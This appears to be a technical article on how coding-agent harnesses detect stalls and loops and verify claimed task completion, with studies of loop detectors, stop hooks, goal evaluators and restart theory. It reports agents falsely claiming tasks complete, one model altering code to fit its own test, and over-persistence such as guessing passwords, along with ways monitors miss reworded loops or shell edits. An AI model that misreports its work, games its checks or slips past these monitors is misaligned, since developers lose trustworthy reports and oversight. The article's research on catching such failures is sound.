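# Detecting when a coding agent stops early or gets stuck, and checking whether its task is finished

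## How a coding agent's run ends, and how the ending can be wrong

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands without a person approving each step. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, such as a bug report or a feature request, and minutes or hours later finds changed code and a short message. In most systems, the agent's own output ends the run. The task may be unfinished at that point, or the agent may have finished it long before.

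To guard against this, developers have built some programs that watch a run for signs that the agent isn't making progress, and others that check the work when the agent claims to be done. Judging either kind requires knowing what a run consists of and what can go wrong at its end.

### The agent loop

The language model cannot run anything. It takes in text and returns text, and a program around it, the harness, does the rest (some papers say "scaffold"). Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, who read the source code of eleven such programs, define an agent as a model plus a harness. The two work together in a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

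1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use (a shell for running commands, for instance) and the user's request.
2. The model replies, either with a tool call, which is a request to run a particular command, or with a message to the user.
3. If the reply holds a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
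4. The cycle repeats until a reply arrives that holds no tool call.

A run is one attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the record of its steps. The research harness mini-SWE-agent needs only about 100 lines of Python to carry out a run and record the trajectory.

Anthropic's documentation for the loop behind its agent Claude Code describes a session that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In its first reply, the model asks to run the tests, and three fail. In its second, it asks to read the two relevant files. In its third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply is a plain-text sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends.

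That run ended because the model's last reply contained no tool call, not because the tests passed. This basic loop would also have ended if the model had written the same cheerful sentence after its second reply, with nothing edited. Anthropic's page describes the cycle as repeating until the task is complete, but the program stops at the first reply without tool calls, so it stops at the wrong time whenever the model is mistaken about whether it has finished.

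### The ways a run ends

A run most often ends when the agent replies without a command. Barbaste and colleagues report that this is the basic stop condition in seven of the eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. This ending is ambiguous because the last message may be a claim of completion, a question for the user (as Bolin notes), or neither. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on research tasks, describes an unattended run in which the model qwen3.7-max wrote up a hypothesis, output the message "Ready for your next instruction" and ended its turn after about 65 seconds without running an experiment.

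Other harnesses require an explicit submit action. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle several jobs at once, the main agent has to call a finish command, and the harness labels a reply without any tool call an incomplete stop. In *HexaShell* (2026), a harness for agents that control robots by writing code, the finish command also takes a reason, such as that the agent is stuck or that too few steps remain for another attempt. The harness in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) accepts a submission only if the agent's latest program ran without an error. This is a simple completion gate, a check that can send the agent back to work.

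An agent may also stop on purpose when something blocks it, report the obstacle and ask for help, which is called a handoff. The agents in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) have separate actions for handing off and for declaring the task complete. If a harness has no handoff action, the program can't distinguish a handoff from any other reply without a command, and only someone who reads the message can tell the difference.

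The harness can also end the run when the agent reaches a limit on steps, tokens, time or money. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) allowed its agents in mini-SWE-agent 120 commands, 5 dollars and 2,400 seconds per turn. It also showed them a running count of the commands used, because without it they tended to explore the code until they reached a limit and submit nothing. Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns by default, while the makers of the harness Pi chose on principle not to set any cap. Runs also end when there is a crash or the model refuses the request.

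A harness labels a run by how its loop ended, so the label doesn't show what state the code is in. For example, the final text message counts toward Anthropic's turn limit. With a limit of three, the auth.ts session would stop right after the tests passed and return an error, even though the code was already fixed.

### One request, five endings

Take a company that runs a web service and asks an agent to add rate limiting, so that no single customer can swamp it. The request states four requirements:

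1. Each customer key may make 100 requests a minute.
2. A request above that limit receives status code 429, the web's standard code for too many requests, together with the number of seconds to wait.
3. The service runs as several identical processes, and the limit must hold across all of them, so the count belongs in the company's shared database.
4. The health-check address, which monitoring software calls every few seconds, stays exempt.

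In a first run, the agent keeps a separate request count in each process's memory. It writes tests for the first two requirements, sees them pass and reports that rate limiting is in place. But a customer whose requests reach four processes can make 400 requests a minute, and the health check counts against the limit. Nothing blocked the agent, and it had budget left. This is a premature stop, meaning that the agent ended its run before finishing work it could still have done.

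Premature stopping appears to be common on long tasks. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine frontier models chains of 5 to 15 engineering requests. Each request built on the code the agent had left from the previous one and allowed two to four hours of work. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. From a sample of 2,157 final reports, they estimate that in 52% of failed steps the agent reported the step complete and named no gap. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. However, Zeng and colleagues note that their runs cannot show whether more work in the remaining time would have helped, and for the same model on the same step, passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. Some failures also began in earlier steps. A step passed only 14% of the time after a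 failed step, compared with 70% after a passed one.

Partway through a second run, the agent starts the service to test it and gets an error because an earlier copy still occupies the network port. It keeps trying to start the service and getting the same error until the budget is gone. This is a stall, in which the agent keeps acting but comes no closer to finishing. It is also a loop, because the agent repeats the same actions. Other stalls are less obviously repetitive. For example, an agent may switch back and forth between two designs for the counter, each time breaking what the other design got right, without ever issuing the same command twice.

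In the third run all four requirements work by step 20, but the agent continues to step 45, rerunning tests, rereading files and tidying a function that was fine. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured such extra steps by saving the code after every step and later running tests that the agent never saw on each version. The lag is the number of steps the agent takes after the code first passes those tests. Across the four models tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, the median lag in successful runs ranged from 6 steps for GPT-6 Luna to 57 for the open model Laguna-XS.2. The median share of a run that came after the first correct version was between 35% and 60%, and most of that was checking. The extra steps are not necessarily all waste, because the agent cannot see the tests that would confirm it is done, and some checking is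 prudent. But across the settings where the study tracked what happened to a correct version, the agent broke it and ended with a wrong one in 1% to 8% of cases.

In the fourth run, the shared database rejects the agent's login because the password in the configuration file has expired. The agent tries once more in case the fault is temporary, looks where the project's documentation keeps such credentials, completes what it can without the database, and then stops and reports that it needs a valid password. This is a justified handoff. *Knowing When to Stop* calls a handoff premature when the agent gives up before it has gathered enough evidence or attempted a recovery. Guessing passwords would be an example of the opposite error, which the paper calls over-persistence, where the agent keeps using up its budget or tries unsafe workarounds after the evidence shows that it needs outside help.

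The fifth run ends as it should. The agent meets all four requirements, tests the limit with two processes running at the same time, reports what it did and stops. Its closing message might be identical to the first run's.

### Is it progressing, and is it finished?

These endings raise two separate questions, so one detector shouldn't be expected to catch them all. The first is whether the run is still progressing, meaning that further steps bring the task closer to completion. The second is whether the task is finished.

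The agent itself, a completion gate, another model or a human reviewer may judge whether the task is finished, and that judgement can be wrong.

| | Judged finished | Judged not finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Task finished** | Correct acceptance: all four requirements work and the run ends | False rejection: all four work, but the judge sends the agent back |
| **Task not finished** | False acceptance: the limit fails across processes, but the judge passes the work | Correct rejection: the judge notices that the limit fails across processes |

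A false acceptance occurs when a check passes work that is unfinished or wrong, so the user receives defective code as if it were done. A false rejection occurs when a check rejects work that is finished and correct. The agent then takes further steps, which can damage working code, as the third run and the figures on termination lag suggest.

If we treat the agent as the judge of its own work, its premature stop in the first run is a false acceptance. Its needless work in the third run is close to a false rejection, because it already had a correct solution but did not yet treat it as correct.

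The stall does not appear in the table as an error. At every step of the second run, the agent correctly judged the task unfinished and kept working, but the run was still hopeless. The stall shows only when we ask whether the run is making progress. Loop detectors address that question by looking for repeated actions. They help little with the first run, where each step moved the work forward until the agent stopped too soon. In the handoff, which is also a correct rejection, the agent knew the task was unfinished and stopped because someone else had to act next.

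Some researchers build this separation into their scoring. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) scores the true state of the world separately from the agent's own report of being done, but its agents act in simulated physical surroundings, so it offers only an analogy to coding agents. *Async-RBench* keeps the reason a run ended separate from its score.

### Self-tests and hidden tests

Filling in such a table requires knowing whether the task was actually finished. Researchers usually check this by running hidden tests, which the agent never sees, on the agent's final code. In a self-test, the agent itself runs a test that it wrote or found in the project, and it sees the result.

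The best-known scheme comes from SWE-bench, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how it works. Each task starts from a problem that the maintainers of an open-source Python project once solved. The agent receives the code as it stood before the repair and the text of the problem report. Two groups of tests then score its patch, meaning the changes it made to the code:

- The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass on the maintainers' repaired version. They check that the patch solves the problem.
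- The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the maintainers' repair. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

A patch resolves the task only if it passes both groups of tests, and the resolution rate is the share of runs that produce such a patch. For the rate-limiting request, the first group might send 101 requests in a minute, spread over two processes, and check that the last one returns code 429. The second might check that customers can still log in. The agent in the first run would fail because it met only two of the four requirements, and there is no partial credit. Hidden tests are also a judge, so they can make either error in the table, and some of those in SWE-bench reject correct solutions.

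An agent that misreads a task will write self-tests that contain the same misreading, and they will pass. Zeng and colleagues saw this repeatedly. In one case, a model changed the argument order of a mail command to match a test it had written, even though this violated the published standard in its workspace. Ready-made tests that the agent can see help only with the cases they cover. On a web page layout task, an engine built by Claude Fable 5.1 passed every visible test but still sized one class of elements wrongly. The visible tests contained 2 cases of that class, and the hidden tests contained 22.

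Zeng and colleagues' figures also allow a rough count for the table, with the agent's final report as the judgement and the hidden grading as the truth. Out of 100 steps, about 35 passed and 65 failed. The agent made a clean claim, meaning it reported completion without naming a shortcoming, in 73% of the passed steps and 52% of the failed ones. That makes about 26 correct claims and 34 false acceptances. The other 9 passed steps had no clean claim, but they aren't strictly false rejections because the agent still stopped. Overall, 57% of clean claims were wrong, compared with a failure rate of 65% for all steps, so a clean claim was only weak evidence that a step had passed. The error rate varied widely between models. The grading failed 26% of the steps that Claude Opus 5.5 reported complete without reservation, and 82% for Grok 4.7.

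## How supervision systems detect a stall and check a claimed finish

An agent's claim to be finished is weak evidence, so developers use progress monitors to watch its run and completion gates to check its work. Because neither can directly measure how much work the code still needs, monitors count steps or compare commands, and gates rely on a list, a test result or a written condition. Most errors in these systems occur when the substitutes don't match the actual state of the task.

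### Heartbeats and progress counters

The simplest kind of stall is a crashed or hung process. Engineers of distributed systems have long detected this with heartbeats, short messages that a program sends at regular intervals. If the messages stop, something is probably wrong.

Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, apply the idea to AI agents. Their protocol is a version 0.1 proposal that no standards body has endorsed. Each agent registers with a status server and declares how often it will send a heartbeat, from once a second to once every five minutes. If the server receives nothing for 2.5 of these intervals (25 seconds for an agent with a 10-second interval), it marks the agent as unreachable and notifies the people or programs watching. The factor of 2.5 allows for one lost message and some network delay.

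A heartbeat shows only that a process is running. If a separate thread sends it, it can continue while the agent's main loop hangs. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend sending it from the main loop, and they add an optional progress counter. The agent raises the counter after each completed step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message, and declares how long the counter may go unchanged. If that time passes while a task is in progress, the server marks the agent as stalled. An agent waiting for approval or for someone's input is exempt, so in the fourth rate-limiting run, the agent could report that it needs a database password and wait all night without being marked as stalled.

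The counter rises with every completed step, even if the step achieves nothing. In the second run's port conflict, each failed attempt to start the service is a completed tool call, so the agent would never count as stalled under the protocol's definition. A separate, optional time limit on the task would eventually stop the agent, but it would also stop any slow run that was going well.

The counter can also raise a false alarm. If an agent with a declared limit of 10 minutes starts a build that takes 40, the server marks it as stalled because it hasn't completed a step within the limit. To reduce such alarms, Gosmar and colleagues advise setting a separate limit for each agent and, where useful, each type of task. A heartbeat can also include a short code for what the agent is doing, such as waiting for a tool, which helps an operator tell a long operation from a stuck one.

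### Fingerprints of repeated tool calls

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes one of the best-documented loop detectors, which is part of OpenDev, an open-source command-line coding agent. Bui added it after seeing agents repeatedly call the same tool with the same arguments, for instance to read a file that didn't exist. The existing limits on total steps and on consecutive reads took effect too late.

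OpenDev computes a fingerprint for each tool call by hashing the tool's name and arguments. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and identical texts always give the same code. OpenDev keeps the fingerprints of the 20 most recent calls and raises an alarm when one of them appears three times.

In the port conflict, the agent's first two attempts to start the service go through as usual. On the third, OpenDev skips the command and inserts a warning that the agent has made the same call three times and should try something else. A capable agent might now look for the process that occupies the port. If it issues the same command again, OpenDev pauses the run and asks the user whether to allow the call or break the loop. "Allow" lets the call through once and then switches detection back on. "Break" adds a message with guidance and resets the loop. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out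 the warning and pauses at the third call.)

Bui's reason for the pause is that it stops even a model that would ignore a warning. In the example, a person would hear about the problem after four attempts, whereas the original run used up its whole budget. The alert helps only if someone is there to answer it. Overnight, the agent would wait instead of looping, which at least uses less of the budget.

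The fingerprint covers only the call, so the check misses repeated commands whose wording changes slightly. An agent that adds a different harmless option to the start command each time produces a new fingerprint with every call. The check also misses repeats that are far apart, because a command that recurs once every ten calls never appears more than twice in a window of 20.

A harder problem is that good work can look the same as a loop. A developer or an agent can make progress by repeatedly editing code and running the same test command. OpenDev's rule, as Bui states it, does not account for the edits between runs or the test results, so the third test run within 20 calls would trigger the warning and the program would skip that run.

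### The same call with the same result

Adding the result to the comparison removes many of these false alarms. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, define a repeat as a tool call that the agent has made before and that returns the same observation as before. If *aₜ* is the tool call at step *t* and *oₜ* is the output it returned, the signature of the step is

*xₜ* = (*κ*(*aₜ*), *oₜ*)

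where *κ* puts the call into a standard form, so that differences in formatting don't count. The step is a repeat if the same signature occurred at any earlier step:

*sₜ* = 1 if *xₜ* = *xᵢ* for some *i* < *t*, and *sₜ* = 0 otherwise.

A run contains a loop if *sₜ* = 1 for at least one step, no matter how far back the repeated step is. The agent platform OpenHands uses a stricter test. According to Chen and colleagues, it raises an alarm only after four consecutive steps with identical actions and results.

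Under this definition, rerunning the tests after an edit is not a repeat if the results change. The stated reason is that an identical observation adds no new information, which is true as long as nothing else has changed but may not be true after an edit. If all tests pass both before and after the edit, the output may be the same, but the agent has learned that the edit broke nothing the tests cover. The rule still counts that rerun as a repeat. It also misses real loops when the output contains something that always differs, such as the time of day or a process number.

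The following table applies the three rules to the letter.

| Situation | Progress counter | Three identical calls in 20 | Same call, same result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Stall:** same start command, same error | No alarm | Alarm at the third call | Alarm at the second call |
| **Stall:** same start command, same error with a new timestamp | No alarm | Alarm at the third call | No alarm |
| **Stall:** same error, but the agent rewords the command each time | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
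| **Stall:** the agent switches between two designs without repeating a command | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| **Progress:** same test command after each edit, new results | No alarm | False alarm at the third call | No alarm |
| **Progress:** the agent asks every minute whether a slow build is done and gets the same answer | No alarm | False alarm at the third call | False alarm at the second call |
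| **Progress:** one build command runs longer than the stall limit | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

No combination of these rules catches the agent that switches between two designs for its request counter. Catching it would take a monitor that evaluates the content of the work. Researchers have tried other kinds of progress monitor besides loop detectors, such as LivePlan and the ImpasseBench monitor, in controlled experiments, and Meta has used one called Wink in production.

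The harm from a false alarm depends on how the harness responds. OpenDev first issues a warning and skips one call, which an agent can easily recover from. Ending the run at the first repeat would do more damage. In Chen and colleagues' tests of six models, on average 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one, so about two in five looping runs still succeeded. The loops may not have caused the failures, because a hard task could produce both.

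Chen and colleagues use their rule mainly to train the agent. They pair each looping action with the first later action in the same run that breaks the loop, then train the model to prefer the loop-breaking action in that situation. Nobody has to label the examples or know whether the task succeeded. On CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that take many tool calls, this cut the share of runs with loops from 57.3% to 6.1% for the small model Qwen3-8B. The number of steps per task fell from 15 to about 5, while the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model, the training mostly saved steps on tasks it would have failed anyway. With the larger Qwen3-32B, success also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

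Training reduced the agent's attempts to repeat calls much more than blocking the repeats did. When a program refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker. After training, it did so in 13.6% of tasks.

The same work suggests that loops are a particular problem in long runs because harnesses summarize or delete older parts of the record to fit the limited amount of text a model can take in. On CodeGym, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarized it. In a separate test on 300 histories, Chen and colleagues removed only the record of the most recent completed call, and the model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. OpenDev also shortens its record as a run grows. It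 replaces older tool output with pointers to files once the text fills 80% of the available space, and deletes some output at 85%. A harness that does this probably needs its loop detector most when little evidence remains of what the agent has already tried.

### To-do items that block a stop

The first rate-limiting run, which ended with half the requirements missing, is a job for a completion gate.

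OpenDev's gate uses the agent's own to-do list. When the agent tries to end the run, the program checks the list for open items. If it finds any, it adds a message that names them, and the agent continues. Bui introduced these reminders because agents lost track of their standing instructions in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls. An agent told to finish every task would declare success with half the list still open. The program inserts the reminder as a user message because agents in early experiments complied more often with user messages than with system messages.

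OpenDev sends at most two such reminders. If the agent still tries to stop, OpenDev lets it, even with items open. Bui set the limit because some reminders without a limit had sent the agent into a loop of responding to them. OpenDev also sends a single reminder to an agent that keeps working after it has ticked every item.

The gate's decision in the first run depends on how the agent wrote its list. If the items are "count requests per customer", "return code 429" and "write tests", the agent has done all three and ticked them off, so the gate lets it stop. If the agent had copied all four requirements from the request and left two open, the gate would have sent it back. But the agent might also have ticked "limit works across all processes", mistakenly believing that its in-memory counter did that.

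The agent writes the criterion and also decides whether it has met it, so the gate can catch forgotten work but not a requirement that the agent overlooked or misunderstood at the start.

### Scripts that run when the agent stops

A developer can instead write the criterion in a script. Claude Code supports this through hooks, commands the harness runs automatically at set points. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the Stop event occurs when the agent finishes responding, and another event occurs when it marks a single task as complete.

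A stop hook can run any command in the project, so it can test the code directly. For the rate-limiting task, a developer might write a script that starts two copies of the service, sends 101 requests to them within a minute and checks that the last request returns code 429. If it doesn't, the script blocks the stop and gives a reason, such as "request 101 succeeded", which the harness passes to the agent so that it goes back to work. This hook would have blocked the stop in the first run, but only because the developer thought of testing two processes.

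Such a gate can fail if its script returns the wrong exit code. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a script that exits with code 0 doesn't block the action, and one that exits with code 2 does. With most other codes, the harness reports a hook error and lets the action proceed, unless the developer has configured the hook to block on failure. Test programs commonly exit with code 1 when a test fails, so a hook that passes on their exit code could let the agent stop with failing tests unless the developer changes the 1 to a 2.

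Who can change the script also matters. Developers can keep hooks in a project settings file shared by the whole team, and an organization can enforce its own hooks centrally so that a project's settings can't turn them off. Anthropic's guide also mentions that users can ask Claude to write a hook. If the model misreads the task, though, the same mistake may end up in both the code and the check.

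A gate can trap the agent if it keeps blocking attempts to stop, which may happen because the task is impossible or the gate's script contains a mistake. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a stop hook can keep Claude Code running indefinitely. Claude Code gives the script a flag called stop_hook_active, which the script's author can use to prevent this. OpenAI's Codex has the same flag. A demonstration script in a code change for Codex, *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, blocks the agent's first attempt to stop and sends it back to work with an instruction. The script allows the second attempt because the flag shows that it has already blocked one.

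That pattern prevents an endless loop, but a real gate built this way would give the agent only one more chance, then accept the work even if it was still wrong. OpenDev's limit of two reminders has the same effect. A gate could instead keep refusing until the budget runs out, but that makes sense only if the developer trusts the check more than the agent.

### A second model that judges a stated goal

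Many conditions are hard to express as a script. Claude Code's /goal command lets the user state one in ordinary language, for example that all tests in a folder pass, and a second model judges whether it holds. Codex also has a /goal command. Osmani, in *Practical Loop Engineering*, quotes the reasoning that if the user defines success, the agent doesn't have to decide what is good enough and end the loop early.

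Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains the procedure. Each time the agent finishes a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- **Not yet met:** the agent starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
- **Met:** the harness clears the goal and records it as achieved.
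- **Impossible:** the evaluator has concluded that nothing can satisfy the condition, so the harness clears the goal and records a failure.

If the agent answers the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool, the harness stops the loop and returns control to the user. The user can also write a limit into the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns".

The evaluator's main limitation is that it reads only the conversation and can't run commands or open files. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a condition that the agent's output can demonstrate, and to state how the agent should prove the condition is met and what it must not change along the way.

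In the first rate-limiting run, a user might set the goal "rate limiting works and all tests pass". The conversation shows that the agent added a counter, wrote tests for two requirements and saw them pass. An evaluator given only this conversation could easily report that the goal was met, which would be a false acceptance.

A more specific condition works better. The user could ask for the output of two tests. One sends 101 requests across two separate processes and gets code 429 for the last request. The other shows that the health check still answers above the limit. The conversation from the first run contains neither output, so the evaluator should send the agent back and name the missing tests. But the agent writes those tests itself. If its "two processes" are really two objects in one process, the output may still look right, and the evaluator can't open the test file to check.

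The fourth run, with the expired database password, fits none of the verdicts well. The goal isn't met, but it isn't impossible, because the user could quickly supply a new password. An evaluator that returns "not yet met" sends the agent back to a problem it can't solve. If the agent then only repeats its request for a password, the system stops it after several turns without tool use and returns control to the user. If the agent keeps using tools to try other fixes, that safeguard doesn't apply, and the gate has helped cause over-persistence in an agent that was right to hand the task back.

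During long runs, the agent may finish its turn while a build is still running in the background. The harness then skips the evaluation and gives the agent the result as a new turn once the build is done. The agent therefore doesn't have to check every minute, which loop detectors wrongly flag as a stall. After 30 minutes of waiting, the harness prompts the agent to read the output of its background tasks, keep waiting if they are progressing, and fix or stop any that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, and later ones come every two hours. If the session is idle, the harness starts at most three check-ins on its own before it waits for the user. Before Anthropic added that cap in a later version, a forgotten background task could keep the check-ins going indefinitely.

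### Checks that don't rely on the agent's account

A verifier that builds the project and runs its tests separately from the agent doesn't rely on anything in the conversation. Spotify uses independent build and test verifiers for its coding agents. Claude Code offers a related option, the agent hook, in which a second agent inspects files and runs commands before it decides. Anthropic calls agent hooks experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

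Such a verifier catches an agent that reports passing tests when they fail, or that leaves the project unable to build. It checks the work against the project's existing test suite, which predates the request for rate limiting. In SWE-bench's terms, these are mostly PASS_TO_PASS tests. They can show that the agent broke nothing, but a new feature usually has no FAIL_TO_PASS tests until someone writes them. In the first run, the project builds and the agent's two new tests pass, so the verifier accepts the work unless the health-check problem breaks an old test. If it rejects the work, the harness can return the build or test output to the agent, which is more specific than a reminder to finish.

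It is faster to check whether the agent's latest test results are still valid than to run everything again. Suppose the agent runs the tests at step 12 and they pass. At step 15 it breaks the counter while tidying it, and at step 16 it reports success. Its report describes the test results accurately, but those results are for the code as it was before the edit. A model that reads the conversation could miss this, but a program can catch it by comparing the time of the last test run with the time of the last edit.

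The vendor of AgentMon, a monitoring product, claims that its Done Gate checks for test results that are older than the last edit. Nobody has to write a criterion for each task because the same one applies to all of them, but it doesn't cover what the user asked for. The first rate-limiting run would pass as long as the agent ran its two tests after its final change. The rule would also block an agent from finishing if its last edit only corrected a comment, and the agent would have to run the tests once more.

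The program also has to detect every edit. Anthropic's guide notes that an agent can change files through shell commands as well as the editing tool, so a hook that watches only the editing tool will miss some changes. A freshness check that relied on such a hook would accept old test results whenever the agent's last change went through the shell. For complete coverage, the guide suggests a stop hook that scans the project's files at the end of each turn.

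## Theory: when acting on an alarm helps

A progress monitor can predict failure accurately and still make results worse, because an alarm affects results only through what the harness does next. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) analyzes a drastic response, in which the harness abandons the flagged run, restores the original code and gives the remaining budget to a fresh run.

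### The gain from restarting flagged runs

Four quantities determine how restarts change the success rate:

- *q* is the chance that the current run succeeds if it continues.
- *p* is the chance that a fresh run succeeds within the remaining budget.
- *τ* is the true alarm rate, the share of runs heading for failure that the monitor flags.
- *φ* is the false alarm rate, the share of runs heading for success that the monitor flags.

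A restart adds a success when the flagged run would have failed and its replacement succeeds. It costs a success when the flagged run would have succeeded and its replacement fails. Otherwise the outcome stays the same, so the change in the success rate is

*G* = (1 − *q*)*τp* − *qφ*(1 − *p*)

This assumes that the monitor uses none of the budget and that, on a given task, the replacement's chance of success doesn't depend on how the abandoned run would have ended.

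In Jain and Vedam's example, half of all runs succeed if they continue. The monitor flags 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the succeeding ones, so its accuracy is 90%. Out of 100 runs, it flags 45 that would fail and 5 that would succeed. Those 50 runs produce 5 successes if they continue and 50 × *p* if the harness restarts them. The table compares this with restarting every run and with a perfect monitor, which flags only the runs that would fail.

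| Chance that a fresh run succeeds (*p*) | Restart flagged runs | Restart every run | Perfect monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −5 points | −50 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 0 points | −40 points | +5 points |
| 50% | +20 points | 0 points | +25 points |
| 80% | +35 points | +30 points | +40 points |

The monitor's accuracy is the same in every row. Restarting flagged runs helps only if *p* is higher than the share of those runs that would have succeeded anyway, which is 5 out of 50 here.

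Even when an alarm is correct, *p* can be zero. If an expired database password blocks a run, a fresh agent's login will be rejected too, so a restart can at best save money by ending sooner. For the agent stuck on an occupied network port, *p* may be high if the restart also shuts down the old copy of the service.

The monitor also contributes less than the full gain of 35 points, because at *p* = 80% the harness could gain 30 points by restarting every run without a monitor. In this example, the monitor adds the most when continuing and restarting are equally good on average, because all of the gain then comes from choosing the right runs to restart.

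A harness can respond more gently, by warning the agent or undoing its last action. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to any intervention. If an intervention makes a share *r* of the runs that would have failed succeed, and makes a share *d* of those that would have succeeded fail, it helps only when the failure rate without it is above *d*/(*r* + *d*).

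The test used a small model trained to predict failure. It rated a failing example as riskier than a succeeding one about 94% of the time. On a question-answering benchmark, undoing the flagged actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at about 70%. On simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time in a pilot, with *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%. This failure rate was above the resulting threshold of 82%, so the formula predicted a gain, and in the full test warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. None of these were coding tasks, so the rates may not carry over, but a developer could measure *r* and *d* for a coding agent the same way, by running a pilot with and without the monitor.

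### Two situations with the same record

To use the formula on a live run, the harness has to estimate *q* and *p* from what it can observe. Jain and Vedam prove that the record of the run may not contain enough information to estimate them. Suppose an agent has worked for a while without solving the task, and the budget allows one more model call, either in this run or in a fresh one.

- **Slow but reliable:** the current run will succeed on its next call, and a fresh run would need more than one call. The harness should continue.
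- **Fast or never:** a run either succeeds on its first call or never does. This one didn't, so the harness should restart.

Both situations can produce the same record up to this point. A rule based only on the record will then give the same decision in both, and that decision will be wrong in one of them.

Choosing at random limits the loss but can't remove it. If the harness continues with probability *α*, it loses 1 − *α* in success probability in the first situation and *pα* in the second. The larger of the two losses is smallest when they are equal, at *α* = 1/(1 + *p*), where each is *p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 50%, the loss is one third. The same limit applies to a more powerful model reading the same record.

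Information from outside the record can distinguish the two situations. Earlier runs of the same agent on similar tasks show when it usually succeeds. A long run without a solution is a reason to restart if nearly all successes come early, but not if many come late. A test can also measure the state of the task, for example by checking how many of the four rate-limiting requirements currently work.

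Such a signal doesn't have to describe the run in detail. Jain and Vedam show that a summary keeps its full value for the decision as long as it never groups runs that should continue with runs that should restart. A count of steps since the last edit could easily group them, because an agent that is reading carefully may have the same count as one that is lost.

### The test on 194 runs

Jain and Vedam tested restarts and other recovery methods in 194 runs of mini-SWE-agent on 19 issues from SWE-bench Verified, all from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. After every action, a separate program ran the hidden FAIL_TO_PASS tests on the agent's code, so the records show the model call at which each run first solved its issue.

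The main comparison used 130 runs of up to 30 calls each, with five runs for each combination of issue and model. From these records, Jain and Vedam calculated what would happen if the harness abandoned every run still unsolved after 16 calls and gave the remaining 14 calls to a fresh run.

| Model and issues | Runs | Success with one 30-call run | Success with a restart after 16 calls | Change in points |
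| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, first 7 issues | 35 | 82.9% | 85.1% | +2.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, same 7 issues | 35 | 68.6% | 26.3% | −42.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 new issues | 35 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 5 harder issues | 25 | 4% | 0% | −4 |

The gain in the first row comes from one failed run. On one issue, four of Luna's five runs succeeded within nine calls, while the fifth was still unsolved at call 16 and never succeeded. A fresh run on that issue had a 4 in 5 chance of succeeding, so replacing the failed one adds 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29 percentage points. Jain and Vedam also chose the 16-call cutoff because it did best on these same runs. When they chose the cutoff using six issues and tested it on the seventh, restarts scored 7.31 percentage points below a single long run.

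DeepSeek lost so much because many of its successes came after call 16. The restart discarded runs that were about to succeed and left their replacements too little time. A harness that tracked only the number of calls would have treated the two models the same way.

The remaining 64 runs tried other remedies on four of the hard issues:

- In 20 runs with a doubled budget of 60 calls, one succeeded, at call 17, and none succeeded after call 30. Seventeen ended because the agent had sent three invalid tool calls in a row.
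- In a comparison of 40 runs, half had their conversation cleared after three such errors while the edited code stayed in place. None of those 20 succeeded, compared with one of the 20 ordinary runs, and they cost 57% more.
- In four runs, a fresh agent received all the failed patches for its issue as material to learn from. None succeeded.

Jain and Vedam also asked whether the 130 records could justify a decision for a particular issue and model at each of six points in a run. Of the resulting 156 comparisons, 103 had at least one run still in progress. For each, they calculated confidence intervals for *q* and *p*, wide enough to give 95% confidence that all of them held at once. They certified an action only if the two intervals didn't overlap, and the intervals overlapped in all 103 comparisons.

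Five runs per issue were too few for any issue to show a difference between restarting and continuing. Even if all five fresh runs had succeeded and every continued run had failed, the paper's formula would give overlapping intervals, with the one for restarting extending down to 15% and the one for continuing up to 85%. Separating the intervals would take 14 runs on each side, even with the same all-or-nothing results. The count of zero therefore reflects the sample size and is not evidence that restarting and continuing are equally good.

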